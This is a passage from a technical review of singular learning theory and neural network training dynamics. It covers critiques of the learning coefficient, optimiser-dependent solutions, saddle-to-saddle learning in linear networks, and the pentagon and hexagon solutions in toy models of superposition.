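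This is considerable evidence against the view that SGD itself is the main reason networks generalise. It is weaker evidence about circuits, because two networks can give the same 100 labels by different mechanisms, and the Gaussian process has no trained hidden units to compare with the network's. The stopping rule also matters. The modular addition network fitted all its training pairs long before it used rotations, so a run stopped at that point would have contained a memorised table. The experiment also measured the total volume of settings that give each function, and a function can have a large volume without having a low λ.

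### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the Mingard study, accepts the Bayesian picture of training but doubts that SLT explains much about it. His *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. SLT abstracts away from both. In his view, networks generalise because far more settings give simple functions than complicated ones, and SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the training data. He also objects that SLT's theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why learners generalise.

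His example is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. He claims this model favours complicated polynomials because they have more directions in which the weights can change without changing the function.

The example doesn't work as intended under the rules in the previous section. Skalse uses a single data point, (1, 1), so the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and every solution has λ = 1/2. If the inputs are varied enough to determine the whole polynomial, each coefficient contributes 1/2, and λ = 5/2 whether the true function is x² or x⁴. The multiplicity is 9 for x² and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler function. The lookup-table model of Lau and colleagues still supports his general point.

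Murfet, the co-author of *Programs as Singularities*, granted the general point in his reply. He distinguished the question of how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks SLT comes close to answering the first, though open questions remain, including how the posterior relates to SGD. He wrote that existing results are "far from resolving" the second, but he thinks SLT does reduce the problem. It gives the expected error on new data as roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is approximately the loss of the solution and ν measures how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. One then has to explain why these quantities are low for networks trained on natural data.

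Another reply in the same discussion defended the link between λ and simplicity in real networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and its position can vary without changing the function. Simpler functions allow more of this freedom. Skalse's polynomials, by contrast, have the same symmetries everywhere. Skalse answered that the link probably holds for neural networks but depends on how the model uses its parameters, so it must be added as an assumption.

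The participants disagreed most about gradient descent. Skalse rejected the complaint that SLT models networks as Bayesian learners, since he considers gradient descent and Bayesian learning similar in practice. A researcher who had worked on λ in modular addition replied that the difference matters far more than many people realise, because without it one can't explain why networks that could learn the general solution sometimes memorise. Skalse responded that the memorised solution also has some posterior weight, so a Bayesian learner would find it occasionally, and asked whether networks find it more often than that. To settle this, someone would have to measure how often training ends in each solution and compare those frequencies with the posterior weights.

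Those weights may be hard to calculate from λ. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that Watanabe's formula becomes exact with enough data, but that with realistic amounts its error could be very large in networks with many parameters. If so, the formula could rank two circuits wrongly even for a Bayesian learner.

### Barriers and waiting times

A sampler that runs long enough visits every region in proportion to its weight, but training may stop long before then. If two solutions lie in separate basins, a run in one has to climb over a barrier of higher loss to reach the other. As Mandt and colleagues note, the time this takes typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. If noise carries a run over one barrier in 1,000 steps, a barrier twice as high would take about a million steps, other things being equal. Training could therefore miss a solution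 with lower free energy.

Chemists describe such waiting times with the Arrhenius law, in which the rate of a reaction is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier, T is the temperature, and k is a constant. The formula does not include the difference in energy between the starting and final states. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but it doesn't visibly turn into graphite because the barrier is too high.

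Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a law of this form on grokking, the delayed jump from memorising the training examples to answering new ones correctly. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53 on 40% of the possible pairs, and 168 of them made the jump. For these he estimated λ before and after the jump, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps the jump took. The fitted line sloped downwards, but its R² was low, so the change in free energy explained little of the variation in how long the jump took.

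Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as consistent with his hypothesis, which he states in words as a waiting time that grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. This is hard to check because he defines ΔF as the free energy before the jump minus the free energy after it, which is positive for a drop, but also states that ΔF is negative. If the definition is right, the downward slope means that larger drops went with faster transitions, the opposite of what he describes. The slope fits his description only if the sign is reversed. Either way, his printed formula makes the waiting time proportional to exp(βΔF), so the line should slope upwards if β is positive, as an inverse temperature should be.

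He repeated the test on 60 very small networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which go through several transitions in one run. He counted a transition wherever a segment of the smoothed loss curve fell by at least 10% of the total decrease. This time the line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when he used a simpler method to find the transitions. He called the result inconclusive.

Both experiments used the difference in free energy between two states and did not measure a barrier, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating barriers to future work. The grokking test also excluded the 332 networks that never made the jump. Some of them might have made it with more training, so the longest waiting times may be missing. Modular addition may not have a barrier of the Arrhenius kind at all. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism improved well before accuracy on new pairs rose,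 which looks more like steady progress than a wait for a rare random event.

Murfet calls the link between transitions in the posterior and transitions during training "not obvious". A later section covers the superposition networks, which provide the most direct comparison of the two.

### Different optimisers, different solutions

Since the Mingard study, researchers have paid more attention to what the optimiser contributes. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser affects both what kind of solution a network learns and how fast it learns. They propose that engineers use this choice to build in preferences for certain solutions, as they already do with architecture.

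A single linear equation shows the effect. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares Muon with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Muon is a newer optimiser that rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every entry separately. Suppose two weights must turn the input (3, 4) into the output 1, and both start at zero. Sign descent moves them by equal amounts and ends at (1/7, 1/7), the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. Muon ends at (3/25, 4/25), the solution with the smallest spectral norm, which for a single row of weights is its ordinary length. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but on the new input (−4, 3) the first gives −1/7 and the second gives 0.

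SLT can't distinguish these solutions by their exponents, because the zero-loss settings form a straight line and λ = 1/2 everywhere on it. More generally, λ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the path of gradient descent does. For example, if a weight is measured in different units, the same learning rate moves it a different distance. This dependence can affect which solutions an optimiser tends to reach, and λ doesn't capture it.

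The choice of optimiser may also change the order in which structure forms. In the settings studied in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. Muon also learns attention heads together, rather than one at a time, in a simplified model with linear attention. In a toy task that combines two types of data, a simplified Muon tended not to learn representations that generalised. The paper attributes this to the loss of SGD's preference for simple solutions early in training. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues in Muon's favour, but compares it with Adam rather than SGD.

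These results don't contradict Mingard and colleagues. Their comparison used test images similar to the training images, and networks with different weights can easily agree on those test images. The linear example shows a disagreement on an input unlike the training example. It doesn't show how often two optimisers produce different circuits in a transformer, and none of these experiments identified the circuits by ablation.

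### What this would mean for prediction

If the optimiser matters as much as the data and the architecture, a prediction about circuits has to specify the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and the distribution of starting weights. The ranking by free energy would still narrow the options, because any successful optimiser has to end where the loss is low. Choosing among the remaining candidates would also require knowing how often a given optimiser reaches each one and whether it can leave again before training ends.

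Findings would also transfer less easily between optimisers. A circuit that reliably forms under Adam might form later under Muon, or not at all, even if each solution's λ is unchanged. Researchers could test this by training many networks with each optimiser to the same loss, keeping the data and architecture fixed, and using ablation to identify the mechanism each network learned. If the proportions of networks learning each mechanism stayed the same, the geometric ranking would not need to account for the optimiser on that task. If the proportions changed, no ranking based only on loss and λ could predict the results, because its predictions would be the same for every optimiser. The retraining experiments on bracket classification, covered later, are relevant to the same question but vary the data.

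## Linear networks: an order of learning that can be calculated

Linear networks have no nonlinear functions between their layers, and mathematicians can follow gradient descent in them from the first step to the last without assuming that it resembles Bayesian learning. A linear network can only compute a linear map, however many layers it has, so it is useless for most practical tasks. But its loss is still a complicated function of the weights, and during training its loss goes through the long plateaus and sudden drops that occur in nonlinear networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the whole course of training for linear networks under some simplifying assumptions.

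### The equation for one mode

When a linear network with two weight matrices is trained on uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the only property of the data that affects training is the input-output correlation matrix, which holds the average product of each output with each input. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, with a strength s.

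Suppose, for example, that the task has two inputs and two outputs, and the correct outputs are

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Adding these equations gives y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂), and subtracting them gives y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The task therefore has a mode of strength 3 for the sum and a mode of strength 1 for the difference.

Saxe and his co-authors assume that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then don't interact, and each one trains like the two-weight network from the first section, with weights v and w and loss ½(s − vw)². For very small steps, gradient descent gives

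dv/dt = w(s − vw) and dw/dt = v(s − vw)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let a = vw be the part of the mode that the network has learned so far. By the product rule, da/dt = (v² + w²)(s − a). Training keeps v² − w² constant, and small starting weights make it nearly zero, so v and w are almost equal and v² + w² is close to 2a. This leaves

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are close to zero. While a is small it grows like exp(2st), and it levels off as it approaches s. Solving the equation shows that a mode starting at a₀ reaches half its strength at

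t = log(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s

With a₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 3 gets there at t ≈ 1.33 and the mode of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.45. At a learning rate of 0.001, that would be about 1,330 and 3,450 steps. The network therefore learns the sum first. Given the input (1, 0), it outputs roughly (1.5, 1.5) for a while, until it learns the difference and outputs (2, 1). An experimenter can also use the equation to work out how to reverse the order. If the correct outputs were 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁, the difference would have strength 3 and the network would learn it first.

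How cleanly the stages separate depends on the starting value:

| Starting value a₀ | Strength 3 half learned at | Strength 1 half learned at | Progress of the weaker mode when the stronger is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | t = 0.56 | t = 1.10 | 25% |
| 0.001 | t = 1.33 | t = 3.45 | 1.4% |
| 0.000001 | t = 2.49 | t = 6.91 | 0.014% |

Adding layers separates the learning of the two modes more sharply. With three weight matrices, the same argument gives da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a). For a₀ = 0.001, the weaker mode has made only 0.3% of its progress when the stronger one is half learned.

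Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree, so patterns on nearby branches had similar features. They started the networks from small random weights, which do not satisfy the alignment assumption. The modes still rose along curves close to the predicted ones, and so did those of a network with tanh activations. Saxe and colleagues caution that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

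### Why the loss stalls

In the example, the loss starts at ½(3² + 1²) = 5. Learning the stronger mode removes 4.5 of it, and learning the weaker one removes the remaining 0.5. With a₀ = 0.000001, the loss has fallen to about 0.5 by t = 3.2 and is still above 0.4 at t = 5.8. The weaker mode grows throughout this plateau, doubling every 0.35 units of t, but it needs about 19 doublings before it is large enough to reduce the loss noticeably.

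The plateau occurs near a saddle point, at which the network has learned one mode completely and the weights of the other are exactly zero. In this example, the gradient is zero in four cases: when the network has learned neither mode, only the stronger, only the weaker, or both. Only the last is stable. More generally, the loss of these networks has saddle points but no local minima apart from the best solutions, so gradient descent cannot get permanently stuck at a worse minimum. A run from small weights starts near the saddle where the network has learned nothing, passes near the one for the stronger mode, and ends at the full solution. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

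Small starting weights also explain why a random start works nearly as well as an aligned one. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so the error is almost equal to the target. In this phase, the component of the weights along each mode grows exponentially at a rate equal to the mode's strength. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that if the weights start at size ε, then by the time the strongest component reaches size 1, the others have grown only to about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For strengths 3 and 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.01. The weights have therefore almost aligned with the first mode before the loss begins to fall, which large random weights would not have time to do.

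### The exact learning coefficient at each stage

Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, a paper written with Watanabe, derived the exact λ of two-layer linear networks for every combination of M inputs, H hidden units, N outputs and target rank r, the number of modes with nonzero strength. The main case is

λ = [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²] / 8

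The main formula applies if |M − N| ≤ H − r and H + r ≤ M + N. When M + N + H + r is odd, one adds 1/8 to its value and the multiplicity m is 2; otherwise m = 1. If the hidden layer is too wide for the second condition, λ = MN/2, the same as for ordinary linear regression with MN coefficients. If it is too narrow for the first, λ = [H·min(M, N) + r(max(M, N) − H)]/2. For the two-weight network, where M = N = H = 1, the main formula gives the same values as before.

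The next table applies the formula to networks with four inputs and four outputs. The loss column is for a task with modes of strength 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Rank of the function | Loss at that stage | λ with 4 hidden units | m with 4 hidden units | λ with 8 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

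With four hidden units, the network has 32 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 16. As training adds modes, the loss falls and λ rises from 6 to 8, so the learned function becomes more accurate but more complex. The free energy formula predicts the same direction of change for a Bayesian learner that receives more data.

The resemblance is limited because the values of λ for ranks 0 to 3 apply to networks whose target has that rank. During training on the full task, the stages at these ranks are saddle points with lower loss right beside them, but the volume law defines λ at a minimum. The values in the table therefore measure the complexity of the function learned so far, not the shape of the loss around the plateau.

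The exchange between loss and λ also doesn't explain why the stages occur. With only 100 examples, the loss term in the free energy is 1,500 lower for the full solution than for the zero function, while the λ term is only about 9 higher, so a Bayesian learner would go straight to rank 4. Gradient descent passes through the lower ranks because the weights of weak modes grow slowly. With eight hidden units (the last column), λ is 8 at every rank, so it can't explain why one mode is learned before another. The equation for a mode doesn't contain the number of hidden units, and Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that widening a linear network hardly changes its loss curve.

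A theorem Aoyagi published in 2024 extends the exact values to linear networks of any depth. If every layer has four units, λ for the zero function falls from 6 with two weight matrices to 5.5 with three and 5 with four or more, while λ for a function of rank 4 stays at 8. Extra layers therefore widen the gap in complexity between functions of low and high rank. Lau and colleagues point out that the theorem gives the lowest λ among all the best solutions. They expect λ at the other best solutions to be close to this value, but are not certain. All these results also assume that the true map is linear and that the network can represent it, a condition that *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states explicitly.

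### Learning one unit at a time in nonlinear networks

Zhang and colleagues argue that the same kind of progression occurs in many nonlinear architectures. They treat a layer as a sum of interchangeable units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters applied across an image) or attention heads. In any such layer, a narrow network's resting points, where the gradient is zero, reappear in a wider network. If one copies a unit and divides its output weight between the copies, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. Units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero.

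Together these facts give a chain of saddles, each with one more working unit than the last. Gradient descent follows the chain if it leaves each saddle along a path where the network's function needs only one more unit. Zhang and colleagues measure a function's simplicity by the number of units it needs. This number is the rank for a linear network and the number of heads for attention, and for a ReLU network it determines the number of kinks.

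They find two reasons why training might follow such a path. In linear networks, the modes grow at different speeds because they have different strengths in the data. In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, including a simplified form of attention without the softmax function, the units grow at different speeds because their random starting weights differ. For example, if a single weight grows according to dv/dt = v² and starts at 0.010, it reaches 1 at t = 99. A weight that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.038 by then. Under exponential growth, the second weight would have reached 0.8 by the time the first reached 1.

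Whether the learned structure lines up with individual components depends on the nonlinearity. In a linear network, every hidden unit takes part in every mode, and the data do not determine how each mode is divided among the units. In the quadratic networks, a single unit learns one part of the task while the rest stay near zero, so a researcher looking for circuits would see a clear effect from removing that unit.

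The two mechanisms also lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. More attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting values among many random draws lie closer together, but more hidden units should make no difference to a linear network. Equal mode strengths should remove all plateaus except the first in the linear network, but only shorten them in linear attention. Zhang and colleagues also used the theory to predict a new case. A linear network that starts from large, low-rank weights should have no plateau at the beginning but plateaus later, and the simulated loss curves had this shape.

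Exact values of λ are harder to find for these networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives one for networks with d inputs, p outputs and neurons that square their input. Each neuron adds (d + p − 1)/2 to λ, up to a ceiling. The proof requires every neuron's weights to be nonzero and generically arranged, so it doesn't cover the saddles where the unused neurons have zero weights.

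### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this picture into a procedure for calculating what a two-layer network will learn next. It applies to networks trained on squared error from very small weights, with units that output zero when their weights are zero. The procedure divides the units into active ones, which already affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny. Let r(x) be the remaining error of the active units on input x. The utility of a dormant unit i is the average agreement between its output and that error:

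Uᵢ = average over x of fᵢ(x) · r(x)

In the first step, which corresponds to a plateau in the loss, every dormant unit turns towards the direction of greatest utility while its weights slowly grow. The dormant units don't affect one another at this stage, because none of them changes the error noticeably. The first to reach size 1 becomes active. In the second step, which corresponds to a drop, all active units adjust together until the loss stops falling. The procedure then repeats with the new error.

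For one mode of a linear network, the utility is s·vw. When v² + w² = 1, the utility is largest at v = w, where it equals s/2. In that direction, the length of the weight vector grows at the rate s, so the product a = vw grows at the rate 2s, as in the equation of Saxe and colleagues.

The division into two steps works because a small unit changes direction much faster than it changes length. Kunin and colleagues prove that, as the starting weights go to zero, the procedure agrees with gradient descent for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. For other networks they compare the procedure with simulations, and it matched the training of fully connected linear networks, a simplified transformer with linear attention, and networks that learn modular addition, which a later section covers.

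In the attention model, the procedure predicts the order of learning and the loss at each plateau from the statistics of the data alone. The time of each drop also depends on how large the leading dormant head happens to be, and the formula gives only a lower bound on that time. Kunin and colleagues ran the two steps numerically to get close agreement on timing.

### Where the calculation stops working

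The first difficulty is that inputs may be correlated or have different variances. Suppose x₁ has variance 4 and x₂ has variance 1, and the correct outputs are y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂. The input-output correlations are then 4 and 3. If each mode starts at 0.001, gradient descent learns the first half-way by t ≈ 0.86 and the second by t ≈ 1.33, even though learning the second reduces the loss by 4.5 and learning the first reduces it by 2. The order of learning follows each mode's correlation with the remaining error, which can differ from the order of how much each mode reduces the loss.

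When the inputs are correlated, the modes of the input-output matrix can also interfere with each other, and the derivation for a single mode no longer applies. Kunin and colleagues conjecture a general sequence in which the network recalculates the leading correlation after each drop in the loss. The conjecture fitted their simulations with correlated Gaussian inputs well, but they have not proved it. The conjectured loss levels assume that the network reaches the best possible function of each rank before adding another mode. The network doesn't do this in the example with unequal variances, where the best rank-one function uses x₂ but the network learns x₁ first.

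Large random starting weights remove the stages. Training then starts far from all the paths on which a wide network behaves like a narrow one, so it need not pass near the saddles. Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus gradually shortened as they increased the starting weights, and that at intermediate sizes the network still learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

The activation function can interfere too. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so a tanh network begins by aligning its weights with one mode, just as a linear network does. But once the weights have grown, neurons with proportional weights no longer act as one neuron, and nothing keeps the network on the path to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't learn from saddle to saddle in general, although the tanh network that Saxe and colleagues trained followed the linear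 network's curves on their task. The optimiser also matters. Strong modes grow faster because their gradients are larger. Muon removes this advantage, and it learns strong and weak features at the same rate in the experiments of the previous section.

Results for deep nonlinear networks cover only parts of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how a deep ReLU network with small weights leaves the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so at least twice as large in the sixteenth layer. This tendency towards low rank is weaker than the nearly complete alignment in a linear network, and the result covers only the first escape.

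Transformers of realistic size differ from the solved cases in several ways. The attention models in both papers leave out softmax, which converts attention scores into weights that add up to 1. With softmax, a head whose query and key weights are all zero still averages over every position, so it can affect the output, whereas the derivation for linear attention requires that it have no effect. Real transformers also have many layers, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which of them would gain a working unit at each stage. The loss curves of real transformers are often smooth, and Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of many small drops, each from learning one feature. Testing that in a language model would require identifying the features separately and measuring when each one forms, because the total loss would look the same if they all improved gradually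 together.

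## Toy models of superposition: features arranged as polygons

A linear network with two hidden units can store at most two modes of its data, but with a nonlinear function at the output, a layer of the same width can store five or six features. This is called superposition. The layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to draw. These networks also allow the most direct comparison so far between transitions in the posterior and transitions during training.

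### How a narrow layer stores extra features

The network receives a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the network then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. When only feature j is active, output i is (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ before the ReLU. For two different features, the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures how much they interfere.

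Suppose two features share one dimension, with W = (1, −1) and no biases. The input (0.8, 0) becomes h = 0.8, which decodes to (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU then changes this to (0.8, 0), so the reconstruction is perfect. Errors arise only when both features are active. For example, the input (0.8, 0.5) becomes h = 0.3 and is reconstructed as (0.3, 0).

Whether two features should share a dimension depends on how often they are active together. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, sharing gives an average squared error of p²/3. The network could instead reserve the dimension for one feature and always output the other's average value, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without. Elhage and colleagues made comparisons of this kind and also trained ten networks at each setting. In both the calculations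 and the trained networks, the best solution switched abruptly as the features became sparser. The switch comes from changing the data distribution, so it is neither a posterior transition nor a training transition.

A linear network gains nothing from making two features share a dimension. Without the ReLU, the input (0.8, 0) would come out as (0.8, −0.8), and the unwanted −0.8 adds as much error as losing a feature of that size would.

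### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

With m = 2, every feature is an arrow in a plane. If only one feature is active at a time, negative interference does no harm, because the ReLU removes it. Positive interference occurs when two arrows are less than 90° apart. Four arrows can all be at least 90° apart, but with five, at least one pair must be closer. When all the features are equally common and important, even spacing keeps the interference low. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves as they repel one another.

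In a square with arrows of length 1 and no biases, a feature with value μ sends μ to its own output, 0 to its two neighbours and −μ to the opposite corner. The ReLU turns the −μ into 0, so all four outputs are correct.

In a pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.309. With arrows of length 1 and no biases, each neighbour would output 0.309μ instead of zero. The other two corners are 144° away and would output zero. The average squared error would be 2 × 0.309² × ⅓ ≈ 0.064 per active feature.

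The network can reduce this error with longer arrows and a negative bias. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the best values for the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. For the pentagon, the length is 1.170 and the bias is −0.282. Each neighbour then receives 0.423μ − 0.282, which stays negative until μ reaches 0.67 and is 0.141 at μ = 1. But the feature's own output, 1.370μ − 0.282, is slightly wrong, so an input of 0.5 comes out as 0.40 and an input of 1 as 1.09. The average error falls to about 0.016, a quarter of what it was.

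Chen and colleagues concentrated on networks with six features. The outputs in this table follow from their lengths and biases:

| Arrangement | Arrow length | Bias | Own output at μ = 1 | Each neighbour's output at μ = 1 | Loss with six features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 1.170 | −0.282 | 1.088 | 0.141 | 0.069 |
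| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 1.126 | 0.254 | 0.048 |

Dropping a feature adds 1/18 ≈ 0.056 to the loss, because the feature is active in one input out of six and its square averages ⅓ when active. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon avoids this loss but adds about 0.035 in reconstruction errors, so the hexagon has the lower total loss.

Layers with more dimensions show related shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

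Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. Two features in opposite directions get ½ each, and features at the corners of a regular pentagon get ⅖ each. In the trained networks, the values clustered at these fractions and at others that correspond to triangles and tetrahedra. The large layer had mostly divided into small groups of features that did not interfere with other groups.

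How often each feature occurs can affect the shape. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon of five equally common features and made one rarer, and the other four moved into its space. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of features, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. They could explain the collapse by comparing the losses of the two arrangements, because past that point the pairs had a lower loss than the pentagon.

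### The learning coefficients of the polygons

Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss in the sparse limit and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. With six features, they catalogued 18 families of critical points, which differ in the number of corners and in the biases of the features that aren't represented. The bias of an unrepresented feature can be negative, so that its output is always zero, or exactly 1/12, the feature's average value. Outputting the average instead of zero lowers the loss by 1/144 ≈ 0.007. They mark this choice with a plus, so a 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose sixth output is always 1/12. A square can also have dead corners, with biases so negative that their outputs are always zero.

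| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

These values of λ are exact and come from counting parameters. The network has 12 weights and six biases, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 18/2 = 9. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which removes one direction and gives the hexagon λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused feature's two weights and bias can also vary within limits, which removes three more directions and lowers λ by 1.5, to 7. In the 5⁺-gon, those three numbers must have exact values, so λ is again 8.5.

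### The transition in the posterior

With these values, the free energy formula gives

F(hexagon) − F(pentagon) ≈ −0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.75

The 2.75 comes from the prior, a normal distribution that penalises the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases. The difference reaches zero at n ≈ 601, so the posterior should favour the pentagon on smaller datasets and the hexagon on larger ones. Without the prior's contribution, the difference would reach zero at n ≈ 445.

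To check this, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior at many dataset sizes, with ten datasets per size, and classified each sample by its number of corners and positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. They put little weight on the results below 400 examples, where the classification became uncertain and the formula, an approximation for large datasets, may not apply.

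The predicted crossing closely matches the samples only if the sampler omitted the factor of ½ that appears before the squared error in the paper's printed likelihood. The losses used in the prediction omit this factor, and halving them would move the predicted crossing to about 1,320.

### The transitions during training

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started it close to a square, usually one with high loss, to make transitions easier to observe. The loss stayed on plateaus and then dropped, and at each plateau the weights matched a catalogued critical point. Transitions were infrequent, and the paper shows seven runs that had one, from 30 random seeds. In another experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior samples for a dataset of 100 examples, and these also settled on plateaus at the known critical points.

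At every transition Chen and colleagues observed, the loss fell and the SGLD estimate of λ rose. The longest chain of transitions they list goes from a square with one dead corner to a complete square, a pentagon, and then a 5⁺-gon. The estimates are rough. Some were negative for the most degenerate squares, which is impossible for a true λ, and Chen and colleagues rely only on the order of the estimates.

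The posterior and the training runs therefore share the same solutions and general direction, from high loss and low λ to low loss and high λ, but they differ on specific transitions. The switch from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest one in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues never saw it during training. By their formula, at n = 1,000 the hexagon has about 1,700 times as much posterior weight as the pentagon, yet runs stopped at the pentagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may have a low probability per step, and mention distance and high barriers as general reasons why a posterior transition might have no counterpart in training. Elhage and colleagues also had difficulty with gradient descent in two dimensions, and had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

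The 5⁺-gon shows the opposite mismatch. Some runs moved to it from the pentagon, but by the formula it never holds the most posterior weight. The pentagon is ahead of it below about 200 examples, and the hexagon is ahead of it above that. The formula also predicts that the 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon only at about 1,590 examples, whereas the training runs made this move with 1,000. The gap between 1,590 and 1,000 may not be real, because the constant terms are uncertain and an error of 3.4 in their difference would lower the crossing to 1,000.

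Chen and colleagues propose a "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which states that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. This only requires the free energies of the two solutions to cross at some dataset size n. Neither solution has to dominate the posterior, and n does not have to match the size of the training dataset. If the constant terms are equal, a drop in loss together with a rise in λ is normally enough to produce a crossing, so the main way to refute the hypothesis would be to find a training transition in which λ falls.

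They write that the two kinds of transition need not be related, but that it seems reasonable to expect a counterpart for many training transitions. Their analysis supports a counterpart for most of the training transitions they saw. It was inconclusive for two transitions between squares with dead corners, because the crossings would occur at very small n, where slight errors in λ or the constants change the answer. The predicted crossing from a 4⁺-gon to a pentagon is at about 380 examples, well below the size of the training set.

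### What λ adds to sparsity and the bottleneck

In this model, λ rises as the network represents more features, so a low λ cannot explain superposition by itself. Going from five features to six raises λ by 1.5, and each dead corner lowers it considerably. A learner that minimized only λ would represent as few features as possible. Superposition appears because the extra features lower the loss enough to outweigh the increase in λ.

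Sparsity and the narrow layer already explain why extra features can fit. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. In the limit that Chen and colleagues study, the hidden layer contains μWᵢ, whose direction identifies the active feature and whose length gives its value. Two numbers would therefore be enough for any number of features if the decoder could tell every direction apart. The toy network's decoder must reuse W and can only add a bias and apply a ReLU, so nearby directions interfere. The polygons follow from this restriction and the equal treatment of the features, and one can derive them from the loss without using λ.

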